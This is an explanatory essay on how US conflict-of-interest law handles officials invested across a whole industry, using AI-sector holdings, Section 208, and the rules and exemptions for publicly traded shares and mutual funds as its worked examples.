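# Conflicts of interest when officials are invested in a whole sector

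## Three kinds of stake and what each one rewards

A conflict of interest exists when someone who must decide on behalf of others has a private stake in the result. In government the stake is usually financial. A transport official who owns shares in a bridge builder can raise their value by giving that builder the contract, and the public cannot easily tell whether the bid deserved to win. This matters even if the official is not corrupt. *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*, a study by the US Congressional Research Service, describes the danger as a financial stake that sways judgment "even subtly or unconsciously".

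The bridge case involves one official and one company. Suppose instead that an official owns a small share of every firm in an industry and must set a rule for that industry, such as how much safety testing its products need or whether it may build on public land. The official doesn't profit from helping one firm beat another, because the official owns shares in both, but a lenient rule might raise the value of every firm.

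Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, is in roughly this position. He leads the Trump administration's push to put AI data centers on the public lands that his department manages. Much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026), published by the newsroom ProPublica, reports that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of that wealth is in AI companies. The advocacy group Save Our Parks made the estimate, based on the companies' own marketing materials. The range is wide because officials report brackets, not exact values, on federal disclosure forms.

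The Interior Department told ProPublica that Burgum has met his ethics obligations and called the idea that his investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported", according to Bot Mutiny's *Interior Secretary Burgum Holds Millions in AI Investments* (2026), a summary of ProPublica's article. Ethics lawyers ProPublica consulted thought his holdings appeared acceptable under the criminal statute, but Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that White House would have made Burgum step aside. ProPublica's database also shows that 380 of President Trump's appointees or their spouses have a financial connection to the chipmaker Nvidia, and more than 320 have one to Alphabet, Google's parent.

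### One firm, one industry, the whole market

A single-company stake is a holding whose value depends mainly on one firm, such as a block of Nvidia shares. A sector-wide stake is spread over many competing or connected firms in one industry, with little held outside it. A whole-market stake is spread over the whole economy, as in a broad index fund, which buys shares of every company in a market index in proportion to the company's size.

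Real portfolios do not always fit one of the three kinds. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington found in *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* (2026) that the president held between $2.9 million and $9.5 million at the end of 2025 in eleven companies that own, run or equip data centers, up from between $86,000 and $415,000 a year earlier. Taken alone, these holdings look like a sector-wide stake. But the count leaves out his stock in Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the other giants, which would add tens of millions of dollars but whose businesses reach far beyond data centers. The president says that outside brokers choose the trades.

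Investors usually spread their money to cut risk, which has nothing to do with politics. Markowitz (1952) showed the limits of this in *Portfolio Selection*, the paper that founded modern portfolio theory. A failed product or a lawsuit hits one company, and such accidents tend to average out across many companies. A recession or a change in the price of electricity hits many companies together, so spreading money within the affected group doesn't help. Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than the same sum split among railroads, utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

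*Idiosyncratic Equity Risk Two Decades Later* (Campbell, Lettau and colleagues, 2022) splits the movements of a typical US stock into a part common to the whole market, a part common to its industry and a part of its own. Since 1997 the annual volatility of these parts (the standard deviation of returns, weighted by firm size) has averaged 18%, 14% and 28%. The squares of these figures add up, so a single stock has a total volatility of about 36%, a stake spread thinly over one whole industry about 23%, and the whole market 18%. Equal stakes in three firms in one industry would have a volatility of about 28%. These are rough averages over all industries, and AI may well be more volatile than most.

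So an investor who moves from one firm to a whole industry sheds most of the risk that spreading can remove, but keeps the 14% that belongs to the industry. Anything that raises or lowers the value of the industry as a whole, including government decisions, still affects the entire stake.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than those who cause it. Data centers can raise electricity prices, and CREW notes that communities, rather than the companies, can bear the cost of the infrastructure data centers need. An official who owns only data-center firms bears none of these costs through the portfolio. An official with a whole-market fund bears some of them, because the fund holds shares in factories and shops that pay the higher power bills. Costs to households that own no shares fall outside anyone's portfolio.

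### The standard remedies

US ethics rules for the executive branch rely on several remedies. Disclosure requires officials to report what they own so that ethics staff, and for senior posts the public, can look for conflicts. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* (2023) reports 29,141 public filers and 342,892 confidential filers for 2021. Recusal means withdrawing from a matter because of a personal interest in it. Divestment means selling a holding to remove a conflict, and the official can sometimes get a certificate that eases the capital gains tax on the sale.

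In a blind trust, the official transfers assets to an independent trustee, who sells them over time and buys others without telling the official. Each original asset counts as a conflict until the trustee sells it or its value drops below $1,000, because the official knows it was there. A waiver is written permission to act despite a conflict. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, says in *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* that agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal nor divestment is reasonable, for instance because nobody else can readily take over the work.

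Burgum's ethics agreement of January 2025 (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) covers several of these. He promised to sell his shares in Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and a dozen or so other companies within 90 days of confirmation. He also promised to sell a fund of gold-mining stocks. He kept his Arthur Ventures funds because, according to the agreement, his department judged that recusal from matters affecting them would not substantially limit his ability to do the job. The agreement is looser still for broadly diversified mutual funds, which an account manager may buy without asking him first.

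That reasoning predicts how often a motive from the venture funds would come up, but it doesn't address whether the funds give him one. The prediction depends on which decisions count as affecting the funds. Under US law, that depends on how narrowly a decision is aimed and how directly it changes the value of the holding. If a policy of opening federal land to the whole data-center industry does not count, he can keep the funds, take part in the decision, and still comply with the letter of the agreement.

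Disclosure and recusal both presuppose that someone can say which decisions would pay the official, and roughly how much.

### What a decision is worth to the person making it

The sum is simple. An official's gain from a decision is the total, over all the official's holdings, of the amount in each holding times the percentage change in that holding's value:

gain = a₁ × r₁ + a₂ × r₂ + a₃ × r₃ + …

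Here a₁ is the money in the first holding, r₁ is the change the decision causes in its value, and so on for the other holdings. This is Markowitz's formula for portfolio return, with the decision as the only source of returns. Losses are negative.

For Burgum, a policy that raised the value of every AI company in his funds by 1% would be worth between $181,000 and $644,000 on the Save Our Parks estimate. Nobody knows whether data centers on federal land would raise values that much. Many companies market themselves as AI businesses, and cheaper computing may matter a lot to some and very little to others. The formula replaces a vague suspicion with two questions, how much the official holds and how much the decision changes its value, and in this case the second is the uncertain one.

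In a hypothetical example, three officials each have $300,000 invested. Official A holds shares in a single AI firm, X. Official B holds $100,000 in each of three AI firms, X, Y and Z, which are equal in size and make up the whole AI industry. Official C has everything in a whole-market fund. They must decide on two policies.

Policy 1 moves 10% of Y's value to X, as might happen when a government contract passes from one firm to the other. X rises by 10%, Y falls by 10% and Z does not change.

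Policy 2 raises the value of all three AI firms by 10% and lowers that of the rest of the market by 2%. Giving data centers cheap electricity, paid for through other businesses' bills, would have roughly this effect.

| | Policy 1: value moves from Y to X | Policy 2: AI up 10%, the rest down 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Official A, one AI firm | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Official B, three AI firms | $0 | +$30,000 |
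| Official C, whole-market fund | $0 | depends on AI's share of the fund |

Official A profits equally from Policy 1, which helps X at a competitor's expense, and Policy 2, which benefits the whole industry, so A's portfolio gives no reason to prefer either. Under Policy 1, a $10,000 loss on Y offsets Official B's $10,000 gain on X. Under Policy 2, each of B's three holdings gains $10,000, for a total of $30,000.

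B's net gain of zero depends on the firms being the same size. If Y were worth twice as much as X, moving 10% of Y's value to X would raise X by 20%. B, with equal sums in both, would gain $20,000 on X and lose $10,000 on Y, coming out $10,000 ahead. In general, when D dollars of value move from Y to X, an official gains D × (x − y), where x and y are the fractions of each company that the official owns. The gain is zero only when those fractions match. An index fund owns the same fraction of every company by construction, so C's net gain is zero whatever the companies' sizes. An official with a hand-picked spread of AI stocks will usually have some small reason to favor one over another, though a much weaker one than A has.

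The formula describes a motive and does not predict conduct. Officials may ignore a $30,000 payoff or never calculate it. Painter, the former Bush ethics lawyer, described two concerns to Newsweek for Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*. The first was that the president or his appointees might pursue policies that increase the value of his stocks, and the second was trading on government information that the public does not have. The formula applies only to the first concern, so an official who never trades and learns nothing secret can still have a large payoff.

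### The break-even share

C's result under Policy 2 depends on how much of the fund consists of AI firms. Call that share s. The AI part of the fund gains 10% and the remainder loses 2%, so C's gain is

$300,000 × (0.10 × s − 0.02 × (1 − s)) = $36,000 × s − $6,000.

C loses $4,200 if AI makes up 5% of the fund and gains $4,800 if it makes up 30%. C breaks even when AI's share is one-sixth, or about 16.7%, because $36,000 × 1/6 = $6,000.

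Any other pair of numbers works the same way. Let a policy raise the sector by g and lower everything else by h. The investor breaks even when s × g = (1 − s) × h. Collecting the terms in s gives s × (g + h) = h, and so

break-even share = h / (g + h).

The break-even share depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the rest of the market falls by the same percentage as the sector rises, the break-even share is one half, and very few diversified investors would profit. If the rest of the market loses 0.5% while the sector gains 10%, the break-even share is below 5%, and an index fund with a modest AI component comes out ahead. AI now makes up a large share of ordinary index funds, so it is far from obvious whether C would gain or lose from a given policy. If a policy lifts the rest of the market too, there is no break-even share because every investor gains, though B gains more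 than C.

A whole-market fund holds each industry in proportion to its size, so C gains exactly when the total value of the market rises. B's gain depends only on the AI sector. Suppose AI is 10% of the market. Policy 2 then adds 1% to the market's total value through the AI firms and removes 1.8% through all the others, a net loss of 0.8%. C loses $2,400 and would oppose the policy on financial grounds. B still gains $30,000, because the losses to other businesses are an externality that B's investment doesn't reflect.

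Hardly any official has all their money in one sector, as B does. The formula covers everything an official owns, so losses elsewhere can offset gains from a sector-wide stake. If B also had $1.5 million in the rest of the market, the 2% loss on that money would be $30,000, which would cancel the gain. B's AI holdings would then be one-sixth of the total, again the break-even share. With $600,000 elsewhere, B would still gain $18,000. A list of an official's AI shares is therefore only part of the evidence about their motive, and news reports that total an official's holdings in a single industry seldom include the rest.

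A similar idea underlies the diversified trust, a relative of the blind trust. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *The Qualified Trust Program* (2017) that no asset the owner puts in may exceed 5% of such a trust, and no economic sector may exceed 20%. By law, the trust's holdings then pose no conflict. The agency reasons in *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012) that official acts are unlikely to move single securities or sectors enough to materially raise the value of the whole portfolio. Under Policy 2, a $300,000 trust with AI at the 20% limit would still be above the break-even share, but it would gain only $1,200, or 0.4% of the portfolio, compared with 10% for B. Another rule matters more for officials who regulate AI, because it bars owners from putting in securities of companies with substantial activities in their main area of responsibility. Few officials have ever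 used these trusts, and the agency calls them a poor fit for people whose duties concentrate on a few industries.

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) applies the same logic to rulers who can take from everybody else. A ruler with a large stake in the productivity of the whole territory takes less, because the ruler bears more of the damage. A ruling majority that earns a big enough fraction of all market income redistributes nothing to itself. In both cases, owning enough of the side that loses restrains the taker, as it restrains C when AI's share of the fund is low.

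Tariffs are a closer match. *Asset markets and individual trade policy preferences* (Feeney and Hillman, 1995) traces the demand for protection to people whose income depends on one industry and who have not diversified. A steel owner gains from a steel tariff and barely notices the higher price of cars. If the owner swaps part of the steel mill for shares in carmakers, the tariff starts to cost them money. Feeney and Hillman's later paper, *Trade liberalization through asset markets* (2004), builds on the idea that people's portfolios influence their attitude to free trade. Both papers are theoretical. According to the 1995 paper, domestic asset markets can in principle lead everyone to support free trade, but the conditions for this will not generally hold.

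Officials, like anyone else, can sell a factory but not their own skills. An official who came from an AI company and hopes to return to one has a stake in the industry's fortunes that selling shares doesn't remove and that doesn't appear on any list of securities.

Suppose an ethics adviser sees that Official A has $300,000 in a single AI firm, X, and recommends spreading it over the industry. A sells two-thirds of the stake and buys Y and Z, which puts A in the same position as Official B. A no longer has a $30,000 motive to favor X over Y, but still has a $30,000 motive to favor the AI sector over everything else.

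## When US law counts an industry-wide decision as a conflict

Suppose Official B works for a US federal agency and has equal sums invested in three AI firms. Whether B may help decide a policy that benefits all three depends mainly on Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. This is a criminal law, and a violation carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if it is willful.

Prosecutors seldom use this law. TRAC Reports' *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, shows two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. The law works mostly through the advice that agency ethics officials give beforehand. Under the *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, the main rulebook on officials' conduct in the Code of Federal Regulations, someone who followed that advice in good faith can still face charges, although the Justice Department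 may take that into account when choosing which cases to bring.

### What a prosecutor would have to show

The official must hold a covered job. According to OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*, the law covers officers and employees of the executive branch and the independent agencies, directors and staff of the Federal Reserve banks, and employees of the District of Columbia. It also covers special government employees, temporary officials who are expected to serve at most 130 days in a year and may keep outside work.

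The law applies only if the official takes part "personally and substantially". Deciding, recommending, advising and investigating can all qualify, so the law can cover an adviser who has no power to sign anything. Peripheral help does not count. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. The investigators ask her how many people the agency may hire. She can answer because staffing numbers are unrelated to the merits of the case.

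The official must know about the financial interest. An official who doesn't know that a spouse bought Nvidia shares last week does not break the law by approving a chip purchase. But an official who reads the monthly statements from a money manager knows what is in the account, even if the manager picked the stocks. In April 2024 the Office of Government Ethics issued an advisory on the conflict risks of managed accounts, including those run by automated advisers.

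The interest need not be the official's own. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an archived summary of the statute, lists the others whose interests count: a spouse or minor child, a general partner, an organization that the official serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating or has an arrangement for future employment. A temporary official who keeps a job at an AI company therefore has a conflict whenever the company has a financial interest in the decision, even if the official owns no shares. Hoping to return to an AI company does not create a conflict, at least until job talks begin.

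Lastly, the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the government's action to the value of the holding. It need not be immediate, but it is not direct if it depends on a chain of speculative events or occurs only through the general economy. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen. The amount does not matter, so a gain of a hundred dollars counts unless an exemption covers it.

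Official C, who holds a whole-market fund, is not disqualified from a decision that lifts the fund only because it lifts the economy, and this covers many decisions. The causal test is harder to apply to B, because it can count the effect on some holdings and not on others. A rule that makes AI developers pay for outside testing costs them money directly. It also hurts a chipmaker if the developers respond by training fewer models and ordering fewer chips, but an ethics adviser could reasonably call that too speculative. An official who owned shares in both kinds of firm might then have a conflict over only the developer shares, although in practice the share prices could well fall together.

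### Specific parties, whole industries and broad policy

All of this applies only if the decision is a "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) limits the term to matters focused on the interests of specific persons or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". In effect, this sorts government action into three tiers.

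A particular matter involving specific parties is a contract, application, claim, investigation or similar proceeding with named participants. The regulation's example is an agency's choice of a contractor to run staff training. The regulation also describes a high-level tax official whose spouse requests a meeting on behalf of a large corporation, which wants to discuss the rules on depreciating equipment and will pay the spouse a fee for arranging the meeting. Depreciation rules apply to a great many businesses, but the request for this meeting is a particular matter, and the fee gives the spouse a financial interest in it.

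A particular matter of general applicability has no named party but focuses on an identifiable class. One example is an Agriculture Department regulation that applies only to companies that run meat-packing plants.

Broad policy directed at a large and diverse group is not a particular matter, so Section 208 does not apply to it. If the Labor Department changes health and safety rules for every employer in the United States, an official who owns shares in a hundred employers can work on the change.

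The law also covers some industry-wide decisions, though people commonly believe it covers only decisions about single companies. A meat-packing rule affects every firm in the industry, perhaps all in the same direction, and an official with money in several of them has a conflict just as an official with money in one does.

It is hard to say where a class stops being discrete and identifiable, and the regulation gives no number. Meat packers count as such a class and all employers do not, but most of the economy falls between the two. A more helpful example in the regulation involves different parts of the same legislation. A proposal for broad health care reform is not a particular matter, because it is meant to affect everyone in the country. Writing the regulations for a section of the resulting law that limits prescription drug prices is a particular matter, because that section focuses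 on drug companies. An official invested in drug companies could help design the reform and then have to withdraw when the work reached drug prices.

### Where AI decisions fall

An export license for AI chips is the easy case. A company asks the Commerce Department for permission to sell particular chips to a particular buyer abroad, so the application is a matter with specific parties. An official who owns a substantial block of the exporter's stock cannot work on it. A rival chipmaker isn't a party, but losing the sale may affect it directly, so owning its shares can also create a conflict.

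A rule requiring safety tests for frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, is a matter of general applicability if it applies only to the companies that build them. Those companies are far fewer than the country's meat packers, and anyone could list them. If the rule also required testing by any business that uses AI to screen job applicants, set insurance prices or answer customers, it would cover companies in nearly every industry and begin to look like the rule for all employers. AI is hard to fit into this test because a small number of firms make the technology and a great many use it. The official who drafts the scope of the rule may therefore also decide whether Section 208 applies to it.

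A national AI strategy is probably broad policy, at least while officials are debating general aims such as faster adoption, more research and a better-trained workforce, but parts of it may not be. If the strategy leads to a rule about who may build data centers on federal land, the example of the drug-price section suggests that work on the rule would be a particular matter, because the companies that build data centers are a fairly discrete class.

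The case of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum shows that this may still not be enough for a conflict. His venture funds hold companies that market themselves as AI businesses and, as far as the public estimates show, are not mainly data-center builders. They would gain from data centers on public land through cheaper or more plentiful computing. Even if the land policy counts as a particular matter, its effect on his funds might not count as direct. That would fit with what the ethics lawyers told ProPublica about his holdings. The requirement that an effect be direct matters a lot when an official's stake is in a sector whose firms buy from and sell to each other.

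A federal measure that pre-empts, or overrides, state AI laws is the most uncertain of the four. State AI laws cover hiring, medical advice, political deepfakes, children's chatbots and much else. A federal law that displaced all of them would affect employers, hospitals, campaigns, software firms and the public in every state, which sounds like a large and diverse group. But a measure that displaced only state safety rules for frontier developers would mainly benefit those few developers, and an ethics adviser would have good reason to treat it as a particular matter. A federal lawsuit against one state over its AI law would be a further complication, because its specific parties are the United States and the state, while the AI companies are nonparties that the case affects.

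An official could therefore pursue the same goal through three forms of decision and face a different rule for each. The legal category depends on the form of the decision and the people it is aimed at, but a stock price may respond to all three in much the same way.

### How much stock an official may keep

Some interests in a particular matter do not disqualify an official. Congress allowed the Office of Government Ethics to exempt interests too remote or inconsequential to affect an official's work, and the office has exempted small holdings of publicly traded securities. The limits depend on the kind of matter, and the holdings of the official's spouse and minor children count toward them.

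| Kind of decision | Publicly traded shares an official may hold and still take part |
|---|---|
| Specific parties: shares in the parties | Up to $15,000 in total |
| Specific parties: shares in other companies the matter affects | Up to $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
| General applicability, such as an industry rule | Up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them |
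| Broad policy for a large and diverse group | No limit, because Section 208 does not apply |

For matters with parties, the 2002 amendments raised one limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and created another of $25,000. The $50,000 limit for general matters was already in force. The Office of Government Ethics published no changes to these limits between February 2023 and March 2026, and its *Public Participation Opportunities* page, which tracks pending rules, listed none in the summer of 2026.

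The 2002 rule illustrates the limits with examples. An employee and spouse who each own $8,000 of a bidder's stock together hold $16,000, which is over the $15,000 limit, so the employee cannot evaluate the bids. An employee who monitors a contractor while holding less than $15,000 of its stock must stop monitoring it, sell the excess or get a waiver once the shares rise to $17,500. This can happen quickly with fast-rising AI stocks, since a $14,000 holding crosses the limit after a gain of just over 7%. In a third example, a member of a Food and Drug Administration committee owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar lung cancer drug on the market. The member may still review a competitor's new drug, even though approval would reduce sales of the existing one, because the existing drug's maker is not a party and the holding is under $25,000.

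An official's total holdings in a sector usually decide whether they can work on an industry-wide rule, so spreading money across the industry does not get around the thresholds. An official with $10,000 in each of four listed AI companies could help write a testing rule for all four, because no holding exceeds $25,000 and the total is under $50,000. The official could also work on a license for one of the companies, unless the license directly affected the other three as well. In that case, the relevant total would be $40,000, which is over the $25,000 limit. An official with $10,000 in each of ten AI companies could not work on the testing rule, because the $100,000 total is twice the $50,000 limit.

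Officials who rely on the exemption also have little to gain. If a rule raised the value of the affected companies by 10%, someone holding the $50,000 maximum would gain $5,000. That might tempt a few people, but it is a sixth of B's $30,000.

The three exemptions don't cover shares in private companies. Shares qualify only if they are publicly traded, which for ordinary stock means registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange. An official with $2,000 in an unlisted AI startup would have to withdraw from work on a testing rule that directly affected the startup, while a colleague with $25,000 in Microsoft could help write the rule.

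There is a plausible reason for this. A dollar limit works only if the official can check the value on any day and sell the excess, as the employee with $17,500 could by leaving a standing order with a broker. Shares in a startup have no daily price, and the owner often can't sell them. A stake valued at $2,000 in the last funding round might be worth ten times that if the company is about to go public. The same reasoning applies to a partnership interest in a venture fund. The share limits therefore don't exempt Burgum's Arthur Ventures funds, whatever their size. Without a waiver, he can act on a decision only if it isn't a particular matter or doesn't affect the funds directly.

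Official B's two policies from the earlier example show what the statute does well and badly. Policy 1 moves a government contract from firm Y to firm X. Because this is a matter with specific parties and B has $100,000 in each firm, B must withdraw, even though the gain on X and the loss on Y cancel out. The limits add up holdings and do not net gains against losses. Policy 2 gives the whole AI industry cheap electricity and earns B $30,000. B must also withdraw if this policy is a rule for AI data centers, and there the law works as it should, but B can probably take part if it is a national energy policy that happens to favor AI heavily.

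There is a good argument for excluding broad policy from conflict-of-interest law. Nearly every official owns something that a national policy affects, so disqualifying them all would leave hardly anyone to govern. Their gains would also be much like those of millions of other citizens with retirement savings. The exclusion applies to both Official C and Official B, but the argument is convincing for C, whose portfolio looks like the country's, and much weaker for B, whose gain from a broad policy is neither small nor widely shared.

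### The president's exemption

The definitions that govern Section 208 exclude the president and vice president, as well as members of Congress and federal judges, who answer to separate rules. The Code of Federal Regulations also exempts the president and vice president from most of the executive branch's conduct standards, though not from those on gifts. The usual justification is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so nobody else can take over a decision that the president must make, as a deputy can when a cabinet secretary withdraws.

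In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump about his reported stock trades. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives a total of 3,555 trades in the first three months of the year. On January 6 his accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock and up to $100,000 of stock in its rival AMD. On January 13 the administration loosened export controls on certain chips that both companies wanted to sell to China. On February 10 the accounts bought at least $1 million more of Nvidia. The same day Vice President Vance announced that the administration had approved the sale of another 41,000 Nvidia chips for a data center in Armenia.

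These two decisions fall into different tiers. The January change set policy for exports of a class of chips, much as the meat-packing rule set policy for one kind of plant. The Armenian sale involved a named seller and a named project. A Commerce Department official who knowingly held $100,000 of Nvidia stock and had no waiver would have had to stay out of both. The president did not have to stay out of either, and the letter, which covers 30 sets of transactions, never cites Section 208.

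The Trump Organization denies that the president or his family had any part in the trades. It says outside institutions manage the accounts with sole authority over every investment and give the family no advance notice. If true, this is a serious answer to the suspicion that he traded on inside information. It would not be a defense under Section 208, if the statute applied to him, because the offense depends on whether an official knows about a financial interest, whether or not he chose it. Warren and Garcia point out that he signed a disclosure report listing the trades. If he read it, he would know that he held Nvidia stock when the next chip decision came up.

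According to the letter, every other recent president sold individual stocks before taking office, moved the money into broadly diversified funds or set up a true blind trust. Section 208 did not require them to. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires presidents to disclose their trades but does not forbid the trades. Warren and Garcia say they want answers to help Congress consider a ban on presidents owning individual stocks. Such a ban would not by itself stop a president from buying a fund made up entirely of AI companies.

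## Why funds are exempt, and how AI exposure passes through the exemption

Section 208 does not apply to the president. The officials it covers may also own funds, and the rules set no limit on the amount for most kinds of fund.

Under the statute, someone who owns part of a fund has a financial interest in the companies the fund holds. Without an exemption, a budget analyst with $3,000 in an S&P 500 fund, which owns shares in about 500 of the largest US companies, would have a conflict in any particular matter that directly affected one of them. The Office of Government Ethics therefore exempts diversified funds, so an official may take part in a matter that affects such a fund's holdings as long as the fund is the only source of the conflict. *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of an employee with $100,000 in several mutual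 funds that own stock in a small computer company. That employee can work on matters affecting the company, and the exemption would still apply if they had $10 million in the same funds.

The Code of Federal Regulations calls a fund "diversified" if it has no stated policy of concentrating in one industry, business, foreign country or state's bonds. The classification depends on the policy stated in the prospectus, the document that describes a fund to investors, rather than the companies the fund owns. An official can find out whether a fund qualifies by reading the prospectus or calling a broker.

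### Why the Office thought funds were harmless

When the Office proposed the rule in 1995, it explained that a typical fund puts only a limited part of its money into any one company and usually owns companies in a variety of industries. Each employee also owns only a small part of the fund, so an official action toward one of the holdings would rarely have much effect on the employee's own finances.

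This is persuasive for decisions about a single company. Nvidia made up 7.5% of an S&P 500 fund in mid-2026. If an export license raised Nvidia's value by 10%, which would be a very large effect for one license, the fund would rise by 0.75%. An official with $300,000 in the fund would gain $2,250, while a colleague with the same amount in Nvidia shares would gain $30,000.

The Office's reasoning is much less persuasive for decisions about an industry. The Office was considering actions toward "any one of the holdings", but an industry-wide rule affects many holdings at once, and the effects add up. If firms that make up half of the fund rise by 10%, the fund rises by 5%, and the same official gains $15,000. Owning only a small part of the fund doesn't justify the exemption, whether a decision affects one company or a whole industry, because someone who owns a millionth of a fund still earns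 the fund's full percentage return on their money.

In 1995 the Office proposed a stricter test, which also required a mutual fund to qualify as diversified under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the main US law on investment funds. For at least 75% of its assets, a diversified fund may not put more than 5% of the fund in any one company or own more than 10% of any company's voting shares. The Office called it "essential" that an exempt fund be diversified in its number of holdings as well as its sectors, because an interest in a fund with only a few holdings could hardly count as remote.

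Fifteen months later the Office dropped the requirement. Four agencies had complained that the test was too complicated for the average employee, and six worried about having one definition for conflicts and another for financial disclosure. The final rule exempted all mutual funds except sector funds.

The Office also turned down a numerical limit. The disclosure rules already limited a fund to 5% in any one company and 20% in any one sector, the same percentages that apply to diversified trusts. The Office thought this worked for a form that employees file once a year, but for conflicts, employees would have to check the numbers each time they acted, while fund managers were buying and selling every day.

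One agency asked to decide for itself whether its staff could use the exemption. The Office refused, because it assumes an interest in a diversified fund is too remote or inconsequential to influence any employee in the executive branch. An official who writes rules for AI developers therefore gets the same exemption as a park ranger. Agencies can still forbid their own staff from holding certain sector funds.

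### What counts as a sector

The exemption for sector funds has a limit of $50,000. Officials with more than that in funds that concentrate on the same industry generally have to stay out of particular matters that affect the funds' holdings in that industry.

In 1996 the Office illustrated the danger with an employee who owns an energy fund and tells staff to draft a regulation dropping some hazardous waste disposal requirements. Utilities then spend less on compliance, which raises their profits and the value of the fund. The Office said it could not call that interest remote. Official B has the same kind of motive in the electricity example.

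The limit applies to everything the official has in the fund, including the part invested in unaffected companies. Three agencies objected to this method in 1996, when the limit for matters with named parties was $5,000. They pointed out that an employee who owned $5,000 of a company's stock could work on its case, but one with $6,000 in a sector fund could not, even if only $50 of that money was invested in the company. The Office kept the method, partly because it was simpler and partly because an employee's interest in the whole sector is often the more accurate measure. The second reason implies that a sector-wide stake can create a conflict even when the stake in each company is tiny.

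The Office's 2000 memorandum identifies a sector by considering whether its companies share regulation, depend on one another and compete. By that standard, health and utility funds are sector funds, while generic "technology" and "venture capital" funds are not. Few venture capital investors benefit, because the exemption covers only funds registered under the 1940 law, and venture partnerships like those of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum usually aren't registered.

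In 2019 the Office amended the memorandum's guidance on internet, computer and information technology funds in Legal Advisory LA-19-06. The Office of Government Ethics' *Sector Mutual and Exchange Traded Funds*, a handout for employees, lists common examples of both kinds of fund. Grouped by subject, some of them are:

| Subject | Sector fund: $50,000 limit | Diversified fund: no limit |
|---|---|---|
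| Computing | Software | Technology; information technology |
| Raw materials | Energy; precious metals | Natural resources |
| Manufacturing and transport | Defense and aerospace; transportation | Industrials |
| Property | Health care real estate | US real estate |
| Places | Japan | Europe; Asia; Pacific |

In each row, the broader category is the diversified one. An official with $60,000 in a software fund would have to stay out of a testing rule for AI coding tools, but a colleague with $5 million in an information technology fund could help write it, even though that fund may own many of the same software firms alongside chipmakers.

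The usual justification for the distinction is that a broader fund has less at stake in any one decision. That is true if the decision affects only software, but a policy that speeds up the building of data centers may help chipmakers, equipment makers, cloud companies and software firms all at once, and the broader fund may well have more at stake. The AI industry covers roughly the same range of businesses that makes an information technology fund look diversified.

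The handout has no entry for funds that invest only in AI, and the three considerations in the memorandum support different answers. AI firms depend on one another, since chipmakers sell to cloud companies, which sell computing to developers. They compete within each layer but much less between layers. They share very little regulation, at least at the federal level. An ethics adviser could reasonably decide either way, and that decision determines whether the official faces a $50,000 limit or no limit.

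Official B holds $300,000 in three AI firms and must stay out of work on industry-wide rules, but could sell the shares, put the money into a technology fund and take part. Confidential filers, the larger group of officials whose disclosure forms the public never sees, don't have to list diversified funds, and must list sector funds only if these are worth more than $1,000.

### Where Alphabet belongs

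Sector funds often own companies from outside their sector, and those holdings do not create a conflict, however much the official has invested in the fund. The 1995 proposal gives the example of a Federal Reserve employee whose biotechnology fund also owns bank stocks. The employee can work on matters that affect the banks because the fund does not concentrate on banking.

The exemption is easy to apply when a company is in one business. It is harder to apply to Alphabet, which sells advertising on Google and YouTube but also develops the Gemini models, designs AI chips and rents out computing power. The Office places Alphabet in the communications sector in Legal Advisory LA-22-02, its 2022 guidance on business lines outside a fund's sector.

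Suppose an official has $200,000 in a software fund that has put 8% of its money into Alphabet, and the official's agency opens an investigation into how Alphabet promotes Gemini on its search page. Alphabet is a communications company, so it falls outside the fund's sector, and the official can work on the case unless it also directly affects software firms in the fund, such as Gemini's competitors. The official's share of the fund's Alphabet stock is worth $16,000. Someone who owned that much Alphabet stock directly would be over the $15,000 limit on stock in a party to the case and would have to withdraw.

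Suppose the $200,000 is in a communications fund instead. Alphabet is in that sector, but Gemini arguably is not a communications business. The official must stay out of the Gemini case if the exemption depends on the company's sector, but can take part if it depends on the line of business. The second approach has some appeal because it matches the exemption to the subject of the decision. But investors can't buy shares in Gemini alone, so a ruling that raises Alphabet's share price by 5% adds the same amount to the fund whether it is about AI or advertising.

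These distinctions matter only for sector funds. An official who holds an S&P 500 fund or a technology fund can take part in the case no matter how Alphabet is classified.

### How much AI an index fund holds

On June 30, 2026, the three largest holdings of the Vanguard S&P 500 exchange-traded fund were Nvidia (7.5% of assets), Apple (6.6%) and Alphabet (5.8%), according to a fact sheet from Vanguard (2026). The ten largest together made up 37.9%. Nine of the ten are technology companies or, like Amazon and Tesla, have large technology businesses, and the other is the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

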